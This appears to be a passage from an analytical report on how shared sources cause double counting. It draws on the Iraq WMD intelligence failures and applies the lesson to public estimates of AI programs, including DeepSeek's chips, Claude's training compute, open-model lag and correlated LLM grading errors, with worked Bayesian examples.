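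The rules that address double counting are mainly in Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which ODNI issued in January 2015. Analysts must number their sources in endnotes and should cite the "most original source" that presents the information in usable form. That would discourage them from citing a magazine article for a defector's claim when they could cite the report of his interview. ODNI also "strongly" encourages, but doesn't require, a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a group. The summary should cover which sources matter most and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting".

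An honest summary of this kind could have told readers that Curveball was behind nearly all the reporting on mobile laboratories. The endnotes alone might not have, because an endnote citing a secret report has to identify the report and its originator, and the originator can be simply the agency that published it. Defense HUMINT and the CIA both published reports from Curveball, so a reader could have seen a long list of documents from two American agencies without learning that one man was the source.

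Analysts can also repeat an error by copying an earlier description of a source's credibility. ODNI requires them to take these descriptions from the original report and to explain any substantial change. Defense HUMINT had called the Iraqi major reliable in its report, so an analyst in 2002 could have followed this rule and repeated the mistake.

FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a more recent supplement, a standard dated December 2, 2024, on how to cite publicly available information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. The standard matters for double counting because many websites and data vendors can repeat a single original claim.

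### Linking recalls to the papers that used a report

An electronic link between the fabrication notice and the Iraqi major's report would have warned anyone who opened the report. If each paper also carries identifiers for the reports it used, a computer can list the papers that need correction when a report is recalled. Directive 206 requires such identifiers but has no rule about recalls.

The search has to include papers that rely on the recalled report indirectly. Suppose an analyst uses report A in paper B, and someone else then uses paper B in estimate C. A search for A finds only B unless the system also looks for everything that cites B. Citing the most original source makes the search easier, but a drafter who relies on B's overall judgment may have no single report to cite.

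Even a complete list of affected papers would not show how much each judgment should change. To determine that, someone has to reconsider each judgment without the report, including any confidence analysts carried over from another subject. And a link works only after someone has issued the notice.

### Listing assumptions and comparing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach step-by-step methods, known as structured analytic techniques. In one of these, the key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and ask why they believe it and what would follow if it were false. The check is meant to expose premises that several judgments share. Analysts who had listed "Iraq has active weapons programs" might have noticed that their interpretations of the evidence about the magnets, the balancing machines and the scientists all depended on it.

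They might also have listed the premise, agreed that it was sound and moved on, because nearly all of them believed it. The useful step is to suppose the premise is false and judge the evidence again.

Analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, puts that comparison in a table. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They then try to eliminate explanations and favor the one with the least evidence against it.

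In 2002 this might have helped the agencies consider the possibility that Iraq had disarmed but was still behaving suspiciously. But adding up the marks can cause double counting. The table below applies the method to the aluminum tubes.

| Evidence | Tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes are for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| NGIC judges that they are highly unlikely to be rocket casings | Consistent | Inconsistent |
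| The CIA judges that they are not for rockets | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Outside contractors judge that they are not for rockets | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| They match Iraq's declared rocket tubes | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 1 | 3 |

This count favors centrifuges, but the CIA and the contractors had both relied on NGIC. If we count the three opinions as one row, the score is 1 to 1. NGIC did not know the rocket's measurements, so its opinion should carry almost no weight, and the remaining evidence favors rockets.

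The count also treats strong and weak evidence alike. An item that is ten times as likely under one explanation gets the same mark as one that is only slightly more likely. Heuer advised analysts to check whether their conclusion depended on a few critical items, which could have helped them find NGIC's mistake, but the table has no column for where each item came from.

Tests of the method have had disappointing results. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a study of 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The analysts used statistics about four tribes to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each one, so their answers could be compared with the correct probabilities. Those who used the method were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate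 than those of analysts who used no particular method.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written reasoning of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the method had not followed all its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. The analysts appear to be the same 50 people as in the other paper, so the two papers should not count as independent tests.

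A separate experiment is more relevant to Iraq because its evidence came from sources of varying reliability. In *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) had 227 people judge six cases. Those who used the method were no more consistent in their probabilities than those who did not.

These experiments used artificial problems with the hypotheses already supplied, so they can't show whether the method helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which may be its main benefit. But they do give agencies good reason not to rely on it to work out probabilities.

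Mandel and colleagues had more success with statistics. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then combined the answers of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Combining answers works because one person's mistakes partly cancel another's, so it would have done little to correct a premise that nearly everyone shared.

### Drawing the shared causes

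Analysts can represent a shared source in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain fact and each arrow points from one fact to another that depends on it. The analyst estimates how probable each fact is given the facts it depends on, and a computer then applies Bayes' theorem to the whole diagram.

A small network for the tubes could start with two boxes, one for whether the tubes were for rockets and one for whether NGIC knew the rocket's measurements. Arrows would run from both boxes to NGIC's opinion, and from there to the CIA's and the contractors' opinions. To keep the example simple, suppose the CIA and the contractors only repeated NGIC's opinion.

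Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that NGIC knew the measurements. If it did, suppose it would reject the rocket explanation 90 percent of the time when the tubes were for something else and 10 percent of the time when they were for rockets. If it did not know them, suppose it would reject the explanation 80 percent of the time either way. The likelihood ratio of its opinion, in favor of some other use, is then

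[(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8)] / [(0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.8)] = 0.87 / 0.31 = about 2.8

If the odds start even, NGIC's opinion raises the probability that the tubes were not for rockets to 74 percent. Someone who treated the three opinions as independent would multiply the odds by 2.8 three times and reach 96 percent. In the network, the two repeated opinions add nothing, so the probability stays at 74 percent.

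The network also makes corrections easier. Once the analyst learns that NGIC did not know the measurements, NGIC's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability returns to 50 percent, and nobody has to remember which other opinions depended on NGIC.

Drawing the sources this way directs attention to the independent signals, which helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants. But leaving out an arrow assumes that two items are independent, so a network that wrongly omits one will double count too. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a Bayesian model for estimating whether AI systems are conscious. Its developers treated many indicators as independent once the feature above them was known, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic and risked double counting. They thought that routing the indicators through shared features partly reduced the problem.

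Large networks also need many estimates. A yes-or-no box with five yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of the five answers. Analysts would have to guess most of them, and a precise result could make the guesses look better founded than they are. Analysts can still get much of the benefit from a sketch without numbers, because drawing it makes them ask whether two reports have a common origin.

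### Origins that secrecy hides

These methods cannot reveal a connection that nobody using them knows about. For the Niger reports, a careful analyst could only have drawn a box marked "possible common source" and guessed its probability.

The sourcing directive makes exceptions for secrecy and urgency. Analysts can leave details out of an endnote if they would raise the paper's classification, and agencies must remove sourcing information before releasing a paper to the public. Agencies may also issue an urgent paper without full sourcing and supply the rest within 30 days. An estimate issued that way on October 1, 2002, could have lacked full sourcing until after Congress voted to authorize force on October 10 and 11.

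The rules also depend on cooperation among agencies, because the National Intelligence Council borrows many of its analysts from them. In November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the Council. With fewer CIA staff, the Council would have fewer people who might recognize a source behind another agency's report.

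Agencies could give each human source a permanent code number and print it on every report from that source. Readers would then see that a hundred reports had come from one person, without learning who it was. But the number could help an enemy who obtained several reports identify the source, because few people have access to the same combination of secrets. For the most sensitive sources, an agency may prefer to have one trusted official check for overlaps and tell analysts only how many separate origins there are. The analysts would then depend on that official's accuracy, and the official could not detect a forger who had sold the same papers to two foreign services.

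## Where public evidence about AI programs shares an origin

Outsiders who judge AI programs from public evidence can often look up where a claim came from, which is an advantage over the readers of the October 2002 estimate. But AI companies keep many of the true figures secret, and a few organizations produce many of the numbers that everyone else repeats, so the same guess can appear in several articles.

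Three of these organizations come up repeatedly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much computing power companies have and how capable their models are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tracks chips and data centers and sells much of its data. Artificial Analysis, a company, tests AI models and combines the results into a ranking, as its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes.

### Who produces each indicator

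| Indicator | Who produces the original data | Who reuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chipmakers, through sales figures and company filings | Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate shipments and fleets; news sites repeat the estimates |
| Satellite images and permits | Satellite companies and local authorities | Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate the size and progress of data centers |
| Training compute | AI developers, who usually keep it secret | Epoch AI and individual analysts estimate it; policy researchers use the estimates |
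| Test scores | Test makers, AI developers and Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI, bloggers and news sites combine and compare them |
| Hiring | AI developers, in job advertisements | Analysts look for signs of plans and resources |
| Procurement notices | Government bodies that publish tenders | Researchers who study military and state uses of AI |
| Published papers | AI developers' own researchers | All of the above |

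The original data are often solid, and most of the guesswork comes from turning them into estimates. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of measurement. A reader could see that estimate in a chip count, an article about Google's computing power, and a forecast of Google's next model, and all three would be wrong if the shipment figure were wrong.

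Other indicators are independent evidence for one conclusion but not for another. A satellite image and a building permit are good separate evidence that a data center is going up, because a mistake in the permit records wouldn't affect the image. They are much weaker evidence about what the building is for. A company would need the same permit, and the site would look much the same from above, whether the company planned to train a new model or run existing ones for customers. An analyst who assumes that large data centers are for training will read both the image and the permit as signs of a large training run, and neither reading is justified if that assumption is false.

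An image that shows no data center is weak evidence that none exists. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that covert data centers may be difficult to detect.

### The path of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as the best American models then on sale. DeepSeek had reported training R1's base model on only 2,048 Nvidia chips, for less than $6 million. Many people in the industry suspected that the company had far more chips.

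Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he thought DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s", which it couldn't talk about because American export controls prohibited them. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on social media. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* reported both remarks and added that most of the doubts about DeepSeek's account appeared to be speculation. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs, Says AI CEO* also attributed the claim to Wang.

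The number had appeared before the interview, in a November 2024 post on X by Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. He wrote that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is a family of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, but also the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with successive versions of the export rules.

Wang gave no source, so he may have heard the figure from Patel, from someone who had read Patel, or from someone else. The matching number doesn't show which, because a round number such as 50,000 could easily appear twice by chance, unlike the wrong weekday in the Niger papers. Suppose that a person with separate information about a fleet of this size would say "about 50,000" one time in five, and that a person repeating Patel would almost always say it. The match is then about five times as likely if Wang's figure came from Patel's, which would raise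 the probability that it did from 50 percent to about 83 percent. That is a good reason not to count Wang as a second source, although he may still have had separate information.

SemiAnalysis published its estimate at length on January 31, 2025, in *DeepSeek Debates*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They estimated that it had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with orders for many more H20s.

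The correction matters a great deal. An H800 can do as many calculations per second as an H100, but an H20 can do only about 15 percent as many. If the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the fleet had the raw computing power of

20,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500

SemiAnalysis's version of DeepSeek's fleet was equivalent to about half the H100s Wang described. The two versions also differ in what they imply about legality. At the time, Chinese companies could still buy H20s legally, and they had been able to buy H800s until October 2023. Wang's version implied that DeepSeek had obtained the entire fleet in violation of export controls. In SemiAnalysis's version, only the H100s clearly raise that suspicion.

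News sites then repeated the SemiAnalysis estimate. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* called it "a finding", although Patel and colleagues had written "we believe". TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* stayed closer to the original by presenting the number as SemiAnalysis's claim. Tsai (2025), in *DeepSeek's True Training Cost*, quoted the Tom's Hardware story on a personal blog, so the estimate reached its readers third-hand. All three named SemiAnalysis, so readers could have traced the estimate to that one firm.

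The same articles reported that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis apparently calculated this cost from its own estimate of the number of chips. If so, the cost is not separate evidence of a large fleet, and overestimating the chips would also inflate the cost estimate.

The claim also appeared in an official document, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which the US House of Representatives' select committee on China published in April 2025. The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were by then restricted from export. "Reportedly" was an honest word to use, since the committee had not counted the chips itself, but readers can't tell from it how many reports there were or who was behind them.

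Some evidence about DeepSeek's chips did come from elsewhere:

- DeepSeek's own figure of 2,048 chips. It covers one training run, so it doesn't contradict a much larger fleet. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.
- The 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that DeepSeek's parent company High-Flyer bought in 2021, before any export restrictions. These are not Hopper chips, and they come on top of the 50,000.
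- DeepSeek's job advertisements, which according to Patel and colleagues boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips. A company that wants to attract engineers has a reason to exaggerate, but its reason has nothing to do with SemiAnalysis's methods.

Together these make a fleet in the tens of thousands quite believable, but none of them supports the specific figure of 50,000 or shows how many of the chips were H100s. The public still depends on SemiAnalysis for those details.

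### Why estimates of Claude's training were too high

Outsiders rarely learn whether their estimates of the computation used to train AI models were right. But on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

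backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's statement that many of the models used "considerably less". The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

Anthropic had corrected an overestimate before. In early 2025 the writer Ethan Mollick described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a 10²⁶-class model. He then added a correction, which Willison (2025) reproduces, saying Anthropic had told him that the model was not that large and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

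Without the company's records, an analyst can estimate training compute in two main ways. The simpler is to count the chips and multiply:

compute = chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

If 50,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, ran for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations. Half as many chips would perform about 0.8 × 10²⁶, so an error in the chip count can move the estimate from one side of the threshold to the other.

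The other way starts from the model:

compute = about 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula counts only those. Anthropic publishes neither number, so analysts have to infer both from what they can observe.

In the LessWrong discussion, forum member Vladimir Nesov revisited his guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, which now looked too high. He had inferred the model's size partly from the cost of serving it, assuming that Anthropic's chips achieve 60 to 70 percent of their theoretical speed when they answer users. If they achieve only about 40 percent, the same money buys fewer calculations, and the model must be smaller than he thought. He also lowered his guess about how much text Anthropic used for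 each parameter.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in use | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens in total | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Calculations, by the formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

Together, the two changes cut the compute estimate by more than three quarters, though neither looks large. The model's size affects the result twice, because Nesov assumed that a larger model would also be trained on more text. Overestimating the size by 44 percent therefore more than doubles the compute estimate, even if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same.

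Nesov's account explains one estimate but does not show that other outsiders used his method, and there is no good evidence that they all shared one. They could all have made the same error without a shared method, because nobody outside Anthropic had the real figure. Everybody had to work from the same few public signs, such as prices, spending and the sizes of chip orders, and fill the gaps with what seemed normal for the industry. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish offered a reason why this would mislead all of them. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is right, anyone who assumed ordinary efficiency would have guessed too high, whether they began with chips, prices or spending.

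When estimates mostly miss in the same direction, a shared assumption is a better explanation than bad luck. If five analysts were each as likely to guess too high as too low, and their errors had no common cause, all five would guess too high only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵).

Nobody can tell from a company's total spending on computing how much went into training any one model, because the money also pays for research and for running models for customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A reader who infers enormous training runs from those figures could easily be wrong.

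Kaplan's disclosure has already spread, and its copies need the same care as the original estimates. McCandlish's posts, the IT之家 article and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) all repeat what one company said about itself. Anthropic is a good source here because it is in a position to know, but its statement doesn't become more reliable when more articles repeat it.

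Applying Kaplan's statement to every Claude model released in 2026 would also be an overcorrection, because the statement covers most of them, not all. Nesov pointed out that the largest, such as Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The error matters in practice because some rules apply only above a certain amount of compute. When Anthropic supported a California law on AI safety, it treated 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation. McCandlish said it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026 because the higher threshold could miss some capable models. A regulator who had trusted the public estimates would have wrongly thought that the old threshold covered some models.

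### How far behind are open models?

Most of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so people who follow the competition between the United States and China often ask how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Several recent estimates fall between three and five months. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they used some of the same test scores.

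Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. On December 3, 2026, 93 days had passed since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All the scores came from one source, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

A day later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) also gave the figure as 93 days. This match is stronger evidence of a shared origin than the one on DeepSeek's 50,000 chips, because 93 was correct only for December 3. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on November 4, and it grew by one each day afterward. EconoTimes wrote that Kimi had caught up "within 93 days", but it had done so in 64. EconoTimes probably took the figure from Raschka's calculation, or from someone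 else's on the same day, and misstated what it measured.

In September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a report on open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes two of its comparisons. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one. In the other comparison, which used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete, the gap was about 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

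SemiAnalysis made its own attempt in August. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) objected to measuring every model with one set of tests, because developers soon master any test that becomes popular. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose tests for each, and found that open models caught up with each era's first closed model about twice as fast as in the era before. They ran most of the tests themselves but took some scores from Artificial Analysis and another public leaderboard.

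| Estimate | Result | Where the scores came from |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | Artificial Analysis |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | 93 days | Artificial Analysis |
| Mozilla, comparison of scores | 3 points | Artificial Analysis |
| Mozilla, comparison of task lengths | 4.4 months | METR |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | Time to catch up halves with each era | Mostly its own tests, some from Artificial Analysis |
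| Epoch AI | About four months | Epoch's index mixes its own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports |

Half of these rely entirely on Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's figure from the METR data is the most useful addition to Raschka's because METR measures something different and collects its data separately.

How much the other estimates add depends on what might have gone wrong. If Artificial Analysis had set up a test badly, SemiAnalysis would probably have avoided the mistake by running the test again. But if an open model's developer had trained it specifically to do well on a famous test, its score would be inflated no matter who ran the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to tests more aggressively, and warns that the gap between open and closed models could therefore be understated. Every estimate of the gap that relies on well-known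 tests would then be too small.

Combining many tests doesn't remove this error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method for putting the results of different tests on one scale, even when no model has been run on all of them. Epoch's index works in a similar way and requires at least four test results for each model. Combining results tends to correct for a lucky score on one test, but it doesn't correct for a developer tuning the model for all of them.

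The estimates also all compare models that the public can use, so they share any error that comes from leaving out private ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American lab finishes its models three months before releasing them, while Chinese developers publish theirs at once, the true gap between the labs is three months longer than every estimate in the table, including the one from METR's data.

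Scores from one producer can also seem to disagree. Mozilla found a three-point gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September, while EconoTimes reported a gap of 11 to 12 points in December. Companies had released new models in between, and Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests from one version to the next. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the two sources had reached opposite views of China's progress.

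### When language models read the sources

An analyst who asks a language model to summarize the public evidence adds another step at which the origin of a claim can be lost. Given the pages about DeepSeek's chips, a model might write that "several reports" put the fleet at 50,000. Like the phrase "multiple sensitive sources" in the case of Iraq's mobile laboratories, this would be true but could hide how much the claim depends on one source. If someone publishes the summary, another model may count it as one more report.

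Most of the language models in an earlier experiment gave little extra weight to exact repetitions, but news sites rewrite what they copy. A model can recognize Tsai's blog post, the Tom's Hardware story and the SemiAnalysis article as one piece of evidence only by following the attributions from one to the next and noticing when an attribution is missing.

Asking a second model is a weaker check than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar mistakes.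 So did the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and both would be wrong on 4 percent. They would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent of questions, so when they agreed, they would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time.

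Now suppose that the models find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 12 percent of them, and that they then agree 60 percent of the time. They are both right on 72 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.12 × 0.6, or 7.2 percent. When they agree, they are wrong

7.2 / (72 + 7.2) = about 9 percent

of the time. Agreement still makes an answer more reliable, since either model alone is wrong 20 percent of the time. But someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than four.

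The models in that study were answering test questions, not tracing news stories to their origins, so we can't assume the 60 percent figure applies to summaries of evidence. But summaries are also likely to share errors because of their sources. Two models that search the web for information about DeepSeek's chips will probably read the same articles, and a mistake in those articles will mislead both.

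The same problem affects the test scores, because language models now grade many of the tests. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in its Intelligence Index on its methods page. Language models do some or all of the grading in tests that make up at least 45 percent of the total score. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

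For its largest test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses graders from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias toward any one family of models. Only one grader decides each point, so a grader's preference for one company's style affects only its share of the results. This also means that the other graders can't catch its mistakes.

In some tests outside the index, three graders vote on the result. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong if each grader were wrong 10 percent of the time.

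| How the graders' errors are related | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8 percent |
| Half of each grader's errors are shared by all three | 5.8 percent |
| All errors are shared | 10 percent |

If all three graders admire a confident but mistaken answer, voting doesn't help.

### Whether official assessments have made this mistake

No official assessment of an AI program is publicly known to have double counted evidence as the October 2002 estimate did. The House committee repeated a press estimate of DeepSeek's chips but identified it as a press estimate, which is a different and lesser fault. The risk that governments might double count such evidence is an inference from how the public data are produced and reused.

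The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Governments keep most of their assessments of foreign AI programs secret, so outsiders can't check their sources. The double counting in the Iraq estimate became widely known only after the search for weapons had failed and investigators had obtained the files.

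## Working through an AI case with shared sources

No government is publicly known to have double counted evidence about an AI program, so an invented case is the easiest way to show how large the error could be. Suppose a state has agreed not to train AI models above a set size, and other governments suspect it of secretly training larger ones.

Researchers have proposed rules of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them limit the number of calculations in a single training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

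In the invented case, five public items point to a violation:

- A newspaper reports that the state has a stockpile of 10,000 undeclared AI chips.
- A think tank estimates that the state has 10,000 undeclared AI chips.
- A foreign legislator publishes a report warning about the stockpile.
- Satellite images show large cooling equipment next to a building in an industrial district.
- Electricity use in that district has risen.

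### From 93 percent to 19 percent

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent chance that the state has a secret AI facility, or odds of 1 to 19. Each item is three times as likely to appear if the facility exists as if it doesn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the analyst treats all five as independent, the odds become

3⁵ / 19 = 243 / 19 = about 12.8

That is a probability of 93 percent.

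Then the analyst checks the sources. The newspaper took its figure from the think tank, and the legislator cited the newspaper. If neither added anything, the three items are one estimate and should count once. That leaves three items:

3³ / 19 = 27 / 19 = about 1.42

The probability falls to 59 percent.

The cooling equipment and the power use come from different sources, but both point to a secret AI facility only if the building holds AI chips. A cryptocurrency mine would need cooling and electricity too. Once the analyst has seen the cooling equipment, high power use is to be expected whatever machines are inside. If the power data therefore add nothing, two items remain:

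3² / 19 = 9 / 19 = about 0.47

The probability is now 32 percent.

Even a real secret facility might not break the agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, discusses a similar imaginary agreement between the United States and China, and points out that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. If a secret facility would exceed the limit 60 percent of the time, the chance of a violation is

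0.32 × 0.6 = about 0.19

An analyst who reported a 93 percent chance of a violation would have made both errors. Correcting the double counting lowers the estimate from 93 to 32 percent. The rest of the error comes from layering, because the analyst would have treated "there is a facility" as if it meant "there is a violation".

The state might also be breaking the limit somewhere else, perhaps in a data center it has declared. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the total rises from 19 to about 21 percent.

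### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows the chance of a violation, originally 19 percent, when one assumption is changed and the others stay as they were.

| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of a facility (5 percent) | 1 percent | 5 percent | 20 percent | 42 percent |
| Number of independent items (2) | 1 | 8 percent | 5 | 56 percent |
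| Likelihood ratio of each item (3) | 2 | 10 percent | 5 | 34 percent |
| Chance that a facility exceeds the limit (60 percent) | 30 percent | 10 percent | 90 percent | 29 percent |

Over these ranges, the starting probability and the number of independent items matter most. The starting probability is hard to improve because even people who study secret AI projects disagree about them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much computing power China could divert before an agreement began without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A passage quoted in the discussion of *additional research for plan a* gives the group's range as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, a 14-fold range. The group says that its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain. The estimate of the number of independent items is easier to improve,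 since an analyst can often find a shared source by following citations.

The last row could matter much more than the table suggests, because the chance of exceeding the limit depends on where the limit is. Suppose the building holds 10,000 H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second. They would need about three days to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the lowest of the proposed limits, and about eight years to reach 10²⁷, the highest. Almost any serious training run in the building would therefore violate the lowest limit, while the building could hardly violate the highest by itself.

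Detailed power readings could help with this step because they can show what the chips are doing. A rise in a whole district's electricity use is much weaker evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the best method its researchers found for disguising a training run escaped detection about one time in seven after a day of readings. The disguise also required 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. Suppose the state uses this disguise, and a facility that stays under the limit does no training at all. If a day of readings shows no training, the 60 percent falls to about 18 percent.

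### When sources overlap only in part

Counting each group of items once assumes that the items overlap completely, but real sources usually fall somewhere between full overlap and independence.

The legislator, for example, may have cited the newspaper but also heard about the chips from an intelligence official. Suppose there is an even chance of this. A legislator with separate information would publish the warning 60 percent of the time if the facility exists and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. One who only repeats the newspaper would publish it 60 percent of the time either way. If there is no facility, the chance of the warning is

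(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

The legislator's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. It is weaker evidence than an independent item, which has a ratio of 3, but stronger than a copy, which has a ratio of 1.

The cooling equipment and the power use can be treated in a similar way. Suppose a secret AI facility would produce each sign 90 percent of the time. If there is no such facility, suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the building houses some other power-hungry business, which would also produce each sign 90 percent of the time. Otherwise each sign has a 10 percent chance of appearing. Either sign alone still has a ratio of 3. But without an AI facility, the chance of seeing both is

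(0.25 × 0.9²) + (0.75 × 0.1²) = 0.21

With one, it is 0.9², or 0.81, so the ratio for the pair is 0.81 divided by 0.21, or about 3.9. That is much closer to 3, the ratio for full overlap, than to 9, the ratio for independence.

The think tank's estimate, the legislator's report and the two physical signs now multiply the odds by 3 × 1.5 × 3.9, or about 17. The chance of a facility is 48 percent, and the chance of a violation is 29 percent.

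An analyst who discarded every item with a shared source or premise would have stopped at 32 and 19 percent. Discarding too much is the opposite error to double counting, and it can be just as harmful if a real violation goes uninvestigated. Satellite images, for example, can't show what the chips inside a building are doing, but FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes them as an additional layer of independent information that can support existing records of where data centers are.

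### A procedure for grouping evidence

The same steps work for other cases:

1. **Trace each item to its origin.** Follow the citations until they reach someone who observed or calculated something. If the trail stops early, treat the item as a possible copy and estimate how likely that is.
2. **Group the items by source, and then by premise.** One item can belong to two groups. If the think tank had based its chip estimate partly on the satellite images, for example, the two groups in the invented case would overlap.
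3. **Ask what would make a whole group fail, and look for it.** The answer is often the most useful thing to investigate next.
4. **Carry the uncertainty forward.** Report the chance of a facility and the chance of a violation separately, and tell readers how many separate origins the evidence has.

In the invented case, the physical signs would fail together if the building housed another power-hungry business. Suppose local records would reveal such a business 80 percent of the time, and the analyst finds nothing. Without an AI facility, the chance of seeing both signs and finding nothing in the records is

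(0.25 × 0.2 × 0.9²) + (0.75 × 0.1²) = 0.048

The ratio for this group rises from 3.9 to about 17, and the chance of a facility from 48 to 80 percent. Another photograph of the same cooling equipment would have barely changed either number.

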